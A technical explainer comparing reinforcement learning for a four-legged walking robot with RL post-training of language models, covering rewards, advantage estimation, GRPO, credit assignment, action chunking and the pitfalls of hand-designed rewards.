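# Reinforcement learning for robots and for language models

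## A walking robot and a question-answering model as learning problems

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, the result receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. People have to supply a way of scoring attempts, but not the right behaviour itself. Researchers developed RL largely on games and control problems, including simulated and real robots. More recently they have applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make them follow instructions, please human judges and solve problems with checkable answers.

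Reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics for robots and language models. The resemblance is easiest to judge by comparing a four-legged robot that learns to walk at a commanded speed with a language model that learns to answer questions.

### The robot

In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a controller for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. Fifty times per simulated second, the controller receives 48 numbers: how fast the body is moving and turning, the direction of gravity, the velocity the operator has asked for, the position and speed of every joint, and the controller's own previous output. These numbers make up the *state*, the description of the situation at that moment. Strictly, they are an observation, because they leave out things that affect walking, such as how slippery the ground is. The controller then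 outputs an *action*, which consists of twelve target positions, one for each joint.

The step from one state to the next is the *transition*. For the robot, physics determines this step, so the same twelve numbers may move the body forward on concrete but make a foot slide sideways on gravel. Engineers can approximate the transition in a simulator, but they have no exact rule for it.

The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz wrote theirs by hand, as a weighted sum of nineteen terms that the simulator computes at every step. One term gives up to 5 points for moving at the commanded velocity, and a robot that is half a metre per second off gets about 3. Other terms add points for lifting the feet, or subtract them for slipping, jerky commands and hard footfalls. The designers want a robot that walks well wherever they send it. That goal is the *true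 reward*, and the formula is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for it.

The trained system is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state. Here it is a small neural network. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states and actions. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a similar robot called ANYmal. They ended each run after 20 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, and sooner if the robot fell.

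A good step now can pay off later, so the algorithm does not judge an action by its immediate reward alone. It uses the *return*, the sum of all rewards from that moment on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1, which Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set to 0.99. At fifty decisions a second, a reward one second away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away about 8% as much.

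Two more quantities follow from the return. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state if the policy goes on behaving as it does now. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after first taking a particular action a. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the robot is tipping to its left. The value of that state is low because a fall is likely. Putting the left foot out still has a positive advantage, even if the return that follows is lower than in steady walking, because the advantage compares the action's expected return with the average for that same state.

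### The learning rule

A policy's behaviour depends on the weights of its network, written θ. Policy-gradient methods estimate which small change to those weights would raise the expected return, make the change, and repeat. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out several forms of this estimate. The one that matters most here is:

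$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The last factor in the formula is the direction in which to move the weights so that the action just taken becomes more probable in that state. The advantage multiplies this factor, so a positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a larger advantage moves them further. The sum runs over the steps of a trajectory, and the E stands for an average over many trajectories. The resulting update raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of actions that did worse.

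The same formula applies to the robot and the language model. It doesn't require differentiating the reward or the physics, so the reward can come from a simulator, a person or a program. The formula does need the advantage, which nobody knows exactly. Roboticists usually estimate it by training a second network, the critic, to predict the value of each state.

### The language model

A language model writes one *token*, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used RL to train GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, describes the writing process in RL terms. The prompt is the first state, and the next token is the action. Adding that token to the end of the text gives the new state, and this repeats until the response is complete.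 The finished response is the trajectory. The language model itself is the policy, because it gives a probability to every possible next token.

The language model's transition rule looks odd to a roboticist because it only adds the model's chosen word to the text. If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is". Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, stress that this rule is both deterministic and fully known. Training therefore needs no simulator of the world, as long as the model only writes text.

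The reward is harder to obtain for a question-answering model than for a walking robot, because a simulator can measure the robot's speed but no instrument can measure the quality of an answer. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe text generation as a decision problem with its reward function missing. Developers supply the reward with either a network that predicts human judgements or a program that checks the answer.

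They also usually set the discount to 1, meaning no discounting, so a correct answer of 300,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 300. A discount below 1 would favour shorter answers.

Value and advantage also apply to language models. The value of a prompt is the expected reward for the model's response to it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) estimated the advantage without a critic by sampling 16 responses to each question, subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 responses are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage.

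Another way to describe the same process is to treat the whole response as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls its set-up a "bandit environment", in which the model receives a prompt, responds and gets a score, and the episode ends. The full term is *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with one choice per situation and no later consequences.

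### From first weights to finished system

The robot's policy usually starts from random weights. Vision-language-action models are an exception because they adapt a pretrained vision-language network to output robot actions. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained their policy in about three hours by running 4,096 simulated robots at once on one graphics processor. Rudin and colleagues trained theirs in under 20 minutes. In that time, their simulated robots made about 147 million decisions, as many as a single real robot would make in 34 days of non-stop walking.

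Both teams then copied the finished policy onto a physical robot and ran it without further learning. The Go1 stayed upright through three kicks of increasing force. ANYmal climbed real stairs, but its map of the terrain was worse than the one in the simulator, and the team capped its speed at 0.6 metres per second. Roboticists call a loss of performance between simulator and hardware the *sim-to-real gap*.

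A language model goes through more stages. The first is *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of web text. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of unrelated web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of the presidency in two sentences and stopped.

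Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known recipe for those later stages. They started with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers. The team tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good people would judge a response to be. In the last stage, the tuned model responded to 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the responses. The team used these scores to train the model to score higher with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. RL with this kind of reward is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT,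 with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. DeepSeek-AI checked final answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and ran generated code against test cases. It trained R1-Zero with RLVR directly after pretraining, without example answers, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI trained its successor, R1, first on several thousand example answers, then with RL, then with a second round of imitation, and finally with RL that combined checked answers with reward models.

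Developers still disagree about the order and number of training stages. According to Lambert, several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models, each with heavy RL in its own domain, and then train a single model to learn the skills of all the specialists. DeepSeek V4 drew on more than ten such specialists.

### How the method passed from robots to text

The language-model recipe descends in part from work on simulated walking. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced a policy-gradient method that learned hopping and walking gaits from simple rewards, and in the same year Schulman and colleagues got simulated two-legged and four-legged bodies to run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the trust-region method on simulated robots, with a reward learned from people's choices between short video clips. Hwangbo,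 Lee and colleagues chose the same algorithm for *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) because of its record on simulated locomotion. Also in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied preference learning to pretrained language models, on tasks that included summarising Reddit posts. Others had been using RL to train translation and summarisation systems on automatic scores since at least 2015, but learning a reward from human judgement of a large pretrained model's writing was a recent step. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), models trained this way outperformed both the human-written reference summaries and much larger models trained only by imitation. InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed in 2022. OpenAI announced the reasoning model o1 in September 2024 with *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), crediting large-scale RL, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1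 appeared in January 2025. Some of the same people worked on both simulated robots and language models. John Schulman led the 2015 work on simulated running and co-authored the InstructGPT paper, and Paul Christiano co-authored the 2017 preference paper, the 2019 paper with Ziegler and the InstructGPT paper.

### What a mistake costs

A simulated robot can be reset after a fall, but a fall can destroy a real one. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a real four-legged robot to walk in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they warn that extensive trial and error can damage legged robots. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's reward penalizes hard footfalls partly to lower that risk.

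The harm from a bad answer is harder to determine. Ouyang and colleagues initially asked their contractors to mark potentially harmful responses, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how the text would be used. For example, a toxic passage does harm in a customer chatbot but may be useful for training a toxicity filter.

Set side by side, the two problems differ on six points:

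| | Walking robot | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Twelve joint targets on a continuous scale, 50 times a second | One token from a fixed vocabulary, or the whole response as a single action |
| Transition | Physics, which a simulator only approximates | Adding the token to the text, a rule known exactly |
| Reward | Hand-written formula | Reward model trained on human judgements, or a program that checks the answer |
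| Feedback | A number at every step | Usually one number per finished response |
| Starting policy | Usually random weights | Pretrained model, usually tuned on example answers |
| Cost of a mistake | A reset in simulation, possible damage on hardware | Depends on what people do with the text |

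## Deciding what counts as an action

The first step in setting up a training run is to decide what the policy chooses and how often. The walking robot's policy chooses twelve joint targets fifty times a second. For the question-answering model, an action can be a single token or a whole response. The choice matters because the algorithm assigns credit and blame to whole actions, so it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single action.

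### Joint targets and tokens

A robot walking for twenty seconds makes 1,000 decisions, each consisting of 12 real numbers. A 1,000-token response also takes 1,000 decisions, each a choice of one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible responses, and a training run that samples a billion of them covers only a negligible fraction.

The robot has at least as many options as the language model. Even if each joint could take only ten positions, a single decision would have 10^12 options and a 20-second run would have 10^12,000. Yet robots usually learn to walk from random weights. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a real robot in about 160,000 decisions, over some 400 attempts and two hours. So the number of possible actions can't by itself explain why language models need to start from pretrained weights.

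Much of the explanation is that joint targets lie on a scale, so bending a knee to 41 degrees does almost the same thing as bending it to 40. A robot's policy typically outputs a centre and a spread for each joint, then draws the target at random from around the centre. If higher draws tend to earn more reward, the update moves the centre up. That makes a range of targets more probable, including ones the robot never tried. Small changes have small effects over most of a stride, though a few millimetres can decide whether a foot clears a stair or catches on it.

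Token numbers are only positions in a list, so their order has no meaning. Token 40,000 might be a piece of a surname and token 40,001 a punctuation mark. The network gives each token its own score, and the algorithm can't try an action halfway between two tokens. A single token, such as "not", can also reverse an answer's meaning. Language models treat related words alike because they learned those similarities in pretraining. A model with random weights would lack these similarities and would almost never produce a correct sentence for the algorithm to reward.

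### What happens after an action

The robot's next state depends on physics, which engineers know only partly. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo and colleagues could describe ANYmal's rigid legs with textbook mechanics, but they had no sufficiently accurate formula for its twelve actuators. So they recorded the real actuators, trained a network to reproduce their behaviour, and put that network in the simulator.

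A language model's next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so the transition has no noise and doesn't need to be estimated. A program can therefore return the model to any point in a response by feeding it the text up to that point, called a *prefix*, and then sample as many continuations as the available compute allows.

A physical robot cannot be returned to the middle of a stumble, because that would mean restoring every joint speed and the exact contact between foot and ground. A simulator can return to any saved state, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* proposed a sampling method, called "vine", that depends on this. The method branches several short runs off from states along a longer one, which gives much better estimates of the advantage than single uninterrupted runs. For physical systems, the same paper offered a version that follows one path at a time.

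Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) applied the branching method to language models in *VinePPO*. They point out that Gym, a standard software interface for RL environments, allows resets only to the starting state, whereas text generation can restart from any point. Their procedure splits a worked solution into reasoning steps. At each boundary between steps, it feeds the partial solution back to the model, samples several continuations, and takes their average reward as the value of that state. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of nine continuations sampled before a step reach the right answer, and six of nine sampled after it do, the step's estimated advantage is 6/9 − 3/9, or about +0.33. The algorithm uses the extra continuations only to estimate advantages, and updates the policy on the original solution.

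Standard PPO relies on a critic to estimate values. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that on mathematics problems the critic barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. Estimating values from sampled continuations instead improved accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, for models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The extra sampling made each round of training longer, but the method reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. A roboticist working on hardware could not get the same improvement this way, because each continuation would require another real run from a state that nobody can recreate.

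### One action or a thousand

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two views of a language model's task. In the token-level view each token is an action, and the response-level view is the contextual bandit described in the previous section.

The two descriptions can lead to exactly the same update. A language model's probability of writing a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

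$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y with the subscript "<t" stands for all the tokens before token t. On the response-level view, the update multiplies the gradient of the left-hand side by the reward R. On the token-level view, it multiplies each token's gradient by the return that follows that token. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return is R for every token, so both views give:

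$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The equality still holds if we subtract the same baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, from R on both sides. In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) derives several popular language-model algorithms from this expression. Cai also notes that machine translation researchers were treating a whole translated sentence as a single action before large language models existed.

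It would be easy to conclude that the sum is what makes language special, but it holds for robots too. The probability of a robot's trajectory τ is a product of policy terms and physics terms:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Changing the policy's weights does not change the laws of physics or the starting state. When one takes the logarithm and then the gradient, those terms vanish and only the sum over the policy's own actions remains:

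$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

An engineer could therefore give a whole walk one score and apply that score to each of its 1,000 commands. The update would be correct on average but very noisy.

The two cases differ in whether new information arrives between actions. A robot that played back 1,000 joint commands written in advance could not respond to its first slip, so its policy has to see each new state before it acts. A language model answering a single question receives no outside information while it writes, so it would lose nothing by committing to the whole response at the start. This and the ability to restart from any prefix are the main differences between generating a response and walking.

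According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the response-level view is appealing mainly because the algorithm has no unknown dynamics to explore. This allows simpler methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model or RL stage. The drawback is that all the tokens in a response share one score.

### The case that it is RL in name only

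Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the usual way of training reasoning models involves little sequential decision-making. They examine GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method DeepSeek-AI used for R1, which scores each response against others to the same prompt. In this set-up, the state is just the sequence of past actions, and the final reward is spread evenly over all the tokens. Under these conditions, they say, the tokens together make up one large action, and the problem is a contextual bandit.

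They then simplify the GRPO objective by dropping the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the original model, and assuming that each update is small enough not to reach GRPO's limit on update size. Every token in a response now has the same advantage, so they move it outside the sum over tokens. If a program marks each response right or wrong, the update raises the probability of the right responses and lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

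This resembles *filtered supervised training*, in which a model writes many answers, a checker sorts them into right and wrong, and the model trains on the sorted answers as if they were examples. The remaining difference is how the answers are weighted. With a success rate of p, GRPO gives each right answer a weight of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1−p)), so rare successes count for more. In the earlier example, with four right answers out of 16, the weights are about +1.7 and −0.6. Samineni and colleagues' filtered method weights right and wrong answers equally.

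They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The percentages of test problems solved by two small Qwen2.5 models were:

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Countdown, 0.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 78.2 | 37.7 | 71.4 |
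| Filtered, right and wrong answers | 55.7 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 65.9 |
| Filtered, right answers only | 51.7 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, wrong answers only | 55.3 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 92.1% on GSM8K, and the filtered method using both right and wrong answers reached 91.5%. The GSM8K results fit the claim that the two methods are equivalent. The Countdown results fit it less well, because on the larger of the two models GRPO leads the filtered method by more than five points and training on right answers alone by almost 18.

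Unlike ordinary supervised training, the successful filtered method samples from the current model throughout training and lowers the probability of wrong answers. It is in effect a policy-gradient algorithm with advantages fixed at plus and minus one half, so its success is better evidence that a simple RL algorithm can work on these problems than that RL is unnecessary.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) later tested a simpler kind of filtering by comparing GRPO with one-off filtered training, using the same prompts and answer checker for both. Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a synthetic counting problem. For filtered training, Chaudhry sampled answers once from the untrained model and trained on the correct ones, trying nine settings for each set of prompts. GRPO used a single published recipe but still scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher. Filtered training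 barely improved on the untrained model's first-choice answers, which were the main measure.

Resampling from the updated model in three rounds recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The other 7.7 points could come from GRPO's fresher samples, as it resampled 300 times, or from its use of wrong answers, which the filtered method discarded. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and it covers only one family of problems. It does show that Samineni and colleagues' result depends on fresh sampling and doesn't extend to training on a fixed set of correct answers.

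#### Why responses get longer

DeepSeek-AI reported that R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and presented this as the model learning to spend more time thinking. Samineni and colleagues offer another explanation. The version of GRPO they study divides each response's contribution to the training objective by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.6 is penalised by 0.006 per token if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.0006 if it has 1,000. This favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones.

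As expected, the average length of wrong answers in their Countdown runs fell at first and then rose substantially, while right answers grew only slightly. When they trained on right answers alone, wrong answers did not lengthen.

Division by length probably explains only part of the growth in responses, though. Chaudhry used a version of GRPO that gives every token the same weight however long its response is, and the trained models still wrote longer solutions, so some of the growth in that experiment must have another cause. On the mixed-difficulty prompts, 8.7% of the GRPO models' test answers reached the limit of 4,352 tokens, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model and 2.0% after filtered training. One possible cause is that longer working helped on the harder problems, where GRPO made most of its gains.

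### Giving different credit to different tokens

The algorithm's designers choose to credit every token equally; text generation does not require it. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept the single reward for a correct final answer and still found which steps had contributed to it, by branching from intermediate steps. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success, so an algorithm that credits them all equally mostly reinforces tokens that barely mattered.

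Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, make a theoretical case for token-level credit. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, a learner that gets only one score per response may have to try all A^H responses to find the best one. They prove that with a score for every token, A^min(ξ+1, H) tries are enough, where ξ (xi) is small when an expert model would concentrate its probability on a few good responses. With a vocabulary of two tokens, responses of three tokens and ξ = 1, the number of tries falls from eight to four, and for a fixed ξ the gap grows exponentially with response length.

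The proof requires correct token scores, which nobody has in practice, so Zhong and colleagues estimated them with DPO. They trained one copy of the model on preference pairs and scored each token by how much more probable that copy made it than the starting model did. Then they ran PPO on those scores together with an overall score for the response. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, the resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. The method changes both the reward and how it is distributed among tokens, so VinePPO is clearer evidence that credit assignment itself matters.

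This should matter more for longer responses. Samineni and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while reasoning models now write 10,000 or more. A robot making fifty decisions a second would take 200 seconds to make 10,000. Spreading credit evenly over such a response is like letting the robot walk for all that time and then scoring only whether it arrived. The response-level update stays correct on average at any length. But one mistake at token 6,000 lowers the probability of the 5,999 tokens before it, which may have been sound, and only a large number of samples will average that out.

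Branching at every step of a long response takes a lot of compute. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead branches at a single well-chosen place. When a response fails, the method prompts the same model to identify its first wrong step, cuts the text just before that step, and samples four new continuations. It then compares the four with one another and trains only on the new tokens, not the shared prefix.

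The method had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with one model and on six with the other. On a set of programming problems, it learned two to three times faster than GRPO. Cutting at a random step did no better than GRPO overall, so restarting helps only if the cut is in the right place. About half the time, the models cut too late and kept the mistake in the prefix. When they did, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 16% of the time on the programming problems, compared with 29% when the prefix had no mistake.

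These gains should be treated with some caution. The scores varied a lot between repeated runs, by almost 12 points either way on one benchmark. Training used olympiad mathematics problems, but none of the methods improved the larger model's score on other problems from the same collection.

### Tools, users and a state that changes

A second assumption in the bandit argument is that the state must be the full text so far. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) replaces the full text with a *Markov state*, a compact description of everything that matters for what comes next. The walking robot's 48 numbers are an attempt at such a description. In a puzzle, the Markov state is the current board. After each move, a separately trained network works out the new board, and the model sees that board instead of the list of moves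 that led to it.

With the same RL algorithm and the same 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 2.5% when the model was given the full history and 76.1% when it was given the current board instead. The same change raised accuracy from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle, but only from 92.3% to 97.1% on Sudoku. These puzzles suit the approach unusually well because the board captures the complete state. It is much harder to say what a complete and compact state would be halfway through a legal argument, or even a proof. Still, the results show that treating text generation as a growing string of past actions is a design decision that can substantially reduce accuracy.

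The bandit description fails more plainly once a model does more than write a single answer. Suppose the question-answering model can search the web. It writes a query, a search engine returns some pages, and the model reads them before it writes the next token. The model did not choose those pages and could not have predicted their contents. Conversations have the same structure. Yuan and Xie write out the transition for a dialogue, in which the state after the model's second reply also contains the user's third message. If the model asks a clumsy question, the user may give a confused reply, which the model then has to deal with.

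Like the robot, a language model that uses search would do much worse if it committed to the whole sequence in advance. The gradient still has the same form. The search results appear in the text, but the policy didn't produce them, so their tokens drop out of the sum, as the physics terms did.

Resets become harder too. A program can feed an old transcript back to the model, but it can't unsend an email or make a user forget the last question. Programming tasks fall in between, because a developer can restore an earlier state fairly exactly by copying the files and running the code in isolation. Developers can also replace the user with a second language model, but real users behave differently from simulated ones, just as real floors behave differently from simulated floors. Samanta and colleagues leave tasks with tools and multi-turn dialogue to future work.

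Samineni and colleagues are therefore right about a large and important class of training runs, in which a model answers one question, a program checks the answer, and every token gets the same credit. Their description does not fit language models that act over many turns. The robotics literature on noisy transitions and delayed consequences is more relevant to these models than it was to chatbots that answer once.

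### Action chunking in robots

While language-model researchers have looked for ways to divide a response into smaller actions, many roboticists have merged small actions into larger ones. In *action chunking*, the policy outputs several future commands at once. *SEAR* (2026) writes this policy as π(a_{t:t+N} | s_t), the probability of a sequence of N commands given only the state at the start. With chunks of ten, the walking robot would make 100 decisions in 20 seconds instead of 1,000, and each decision would consist of 120 numbers.

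*Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) gives two reasons why chunking is often crucial on real robots. First, it keeps motion coherent over time, because a chunk is a single planned movement, whereas a policy that draws every command separately can jitter. Second, it commits the robot to one solution when a task has several good ones. For example, a robot arm can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a policy that chooses again at every instant may waver between the two and hit it.

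Chunks also help with learning from recorded data. A critic learns faster if it adds up several recorded rewards before adding its own estimate of what comes later. Normally this introduces an error, because the later actions in the recording came from an older policy, not the one being evaluated. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) avoids this error by having the critic evaluate the whole chunk, so that the recorded rewards result from exactly the commands being evaluated. The paper proves that the resulting estimate is unbiased as long as the critic's estimate for the state after the chunk is unbiased.

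The drawback is that the robot carries out each chunk without using new observations. A chunk of ten commands lasts a fifth of a second, and a robot kicked just after a chunk starts can't respond until that chunk ends. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) identifies another error with the same cause. Suppose a robot in the recorded data slipped and its next commands corrected the slip. Those commands earned a good reward because they were a reaction to the slip. A policy that outputs them as part of a fixed chunk will make the correction whether or not the foot slips.

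*SEAR* reports that adding chunks to an existing RL algorithm without adapting it gives poor results, and each of these methods does adapt it. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* has the critic evaluate long chunks while the policy outputs shorter ones, so the robot checks its surroundings more often. Both lengths are fixed across states, although the best length probably varies. A robot walking on flat concrete can safely plan further ahead than one stepping onto gravel.

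## Writing the reward by hand

After choosing the actions, the engineer has to write down what counts as doing well. For the walking robot, this is usually a weighted sum of about a dozen measurements. For the question-answering model, it can be just a program that marks the final answer right or wrong.

### A walking reward, term by term

Rudin and colleagues published the full reward for their ANYmal robot. It has nine terms:

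| Term | What the simulator measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), where the error is commanded minus actual velocity | +1 |
| Turn tracking | The same formula, applied to the turning rate | +0.5 |
| Vertical motion | Square of the body's up-and-down speed | −4 |
| Rolling and pitching | Square of the body's tilting rate | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | Squares of joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 |
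| Joint torque | Sum of squared torques, a rough stand-in for energy use | −0.00002 |
| Action rate | Square of how fast the joint targets change | −0.25 |
| Collisions | Number of knee, shank and similar contacts | −0.001 |
| Foot air time | Seconds each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | +2 |

The simulator multiplies every term by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds. A robot that follows its commands perfectly therefore earns 1.5 points a second from the first two terms, or 30 points in a 20-second run.

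The weights are a poor guide to how much each term matters, because they multiply quantities in different units. The torque weight is tiny, but if each of the twelve joints applies 20 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 4,800 and the penalty is about 0.1 points a second. A body that bounces at half a metre per second loses one point a second, which cancels the maximum reward for speed.

The balance between reward terms determines whether walking scores higher than standing still. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second gets 0.02 points a second for speed tracking, out of a possible 1, so walking scores higher as long as its penalties stay below 0.98. If the command is only 0.25 metres per second, standing still gets 0.78, and the penalties for walking must stay below 0.22. A penalty that smooths out a fast gait can therefore stop a robot from obeying slow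 commands.

Engineers find and fix such problems by training a policy, watching it and changing the weights. Rudin and colleagues' early policies followed their commands, but often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low. None of the nine terms directly rules out either fault. The team adjusted the weights until the gait was suitable for the real robot. They included the air-time term partly because longer steps look better. To get Cassie, a two-legged robot, to walk with the same set-up, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

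Five years later the core of the formula is much the same. *CARO* (2026) uses the same weights for speed and turning, and adds penalties for a body height other than 36 centimetres and for feet that slip on the ground. But it subtracts a full point for each collision, a thousand times as much as Rudin and colleagues did. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) gives speed and turning weights of 7 and 5, and penalises differences in air time between the feet to get a regular gait. All three rewards are for four-legged walking, so differences this large suggest that many settings work and that each team stopped at one that looked right.

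*Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) divides this kind of sum into a *task* part, which covers following the commanded speed and turn, and a *style* part, which covers everything else. The division is useful because the operator wants the commanded speed for its own sake, while some style terms measure real harms, such as wear on the motors, and others are only hints about how a good walk tends to look.

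### What trial and error does to a reward

Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced RL users for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars, and every team that described its process had used trial and error. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

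To see how people arrive at bad rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour each with a small grid world. An agent has 200 steps to eat as often as possible. It can eat only in the corner with the food and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can drink only in the corner with the water. Participants chose a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

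Only 47% of the participants chose rewards for which the best policy is still to eat as often as possible when food and water are in opposite corners. One participant reasoned that having neither need is best and having both is worst, and chose −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and 1 for neither. Each number looks sensible, but together they make it best to stand at the water and drink for ever, because the agent then receives 0.3 at almost every step. The walk to the food can take nine steps, and the agent has a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of getting there without becoming thirsty.

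The participants' mistake was to rate each state separately, although the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. About 83% talked about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) also added hints, which were unnecessary because every algorithm on offer could learn from a plain reward for eating.

Trial and error also fits the reward to the algorithm in use. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on the grid world with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and for each discount factor ranked the functions by how much the agents ate. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Among participants who tried several reward functions and settled on one that was valid at least in the easier layouts, 68% had discarded another that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm.

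This is one toy problem, and most of the participants were students. But they had four numbers to set and an explicit measure of success, whereas the designer of a walking reward has nine or more terms and usually judges the result by eye.

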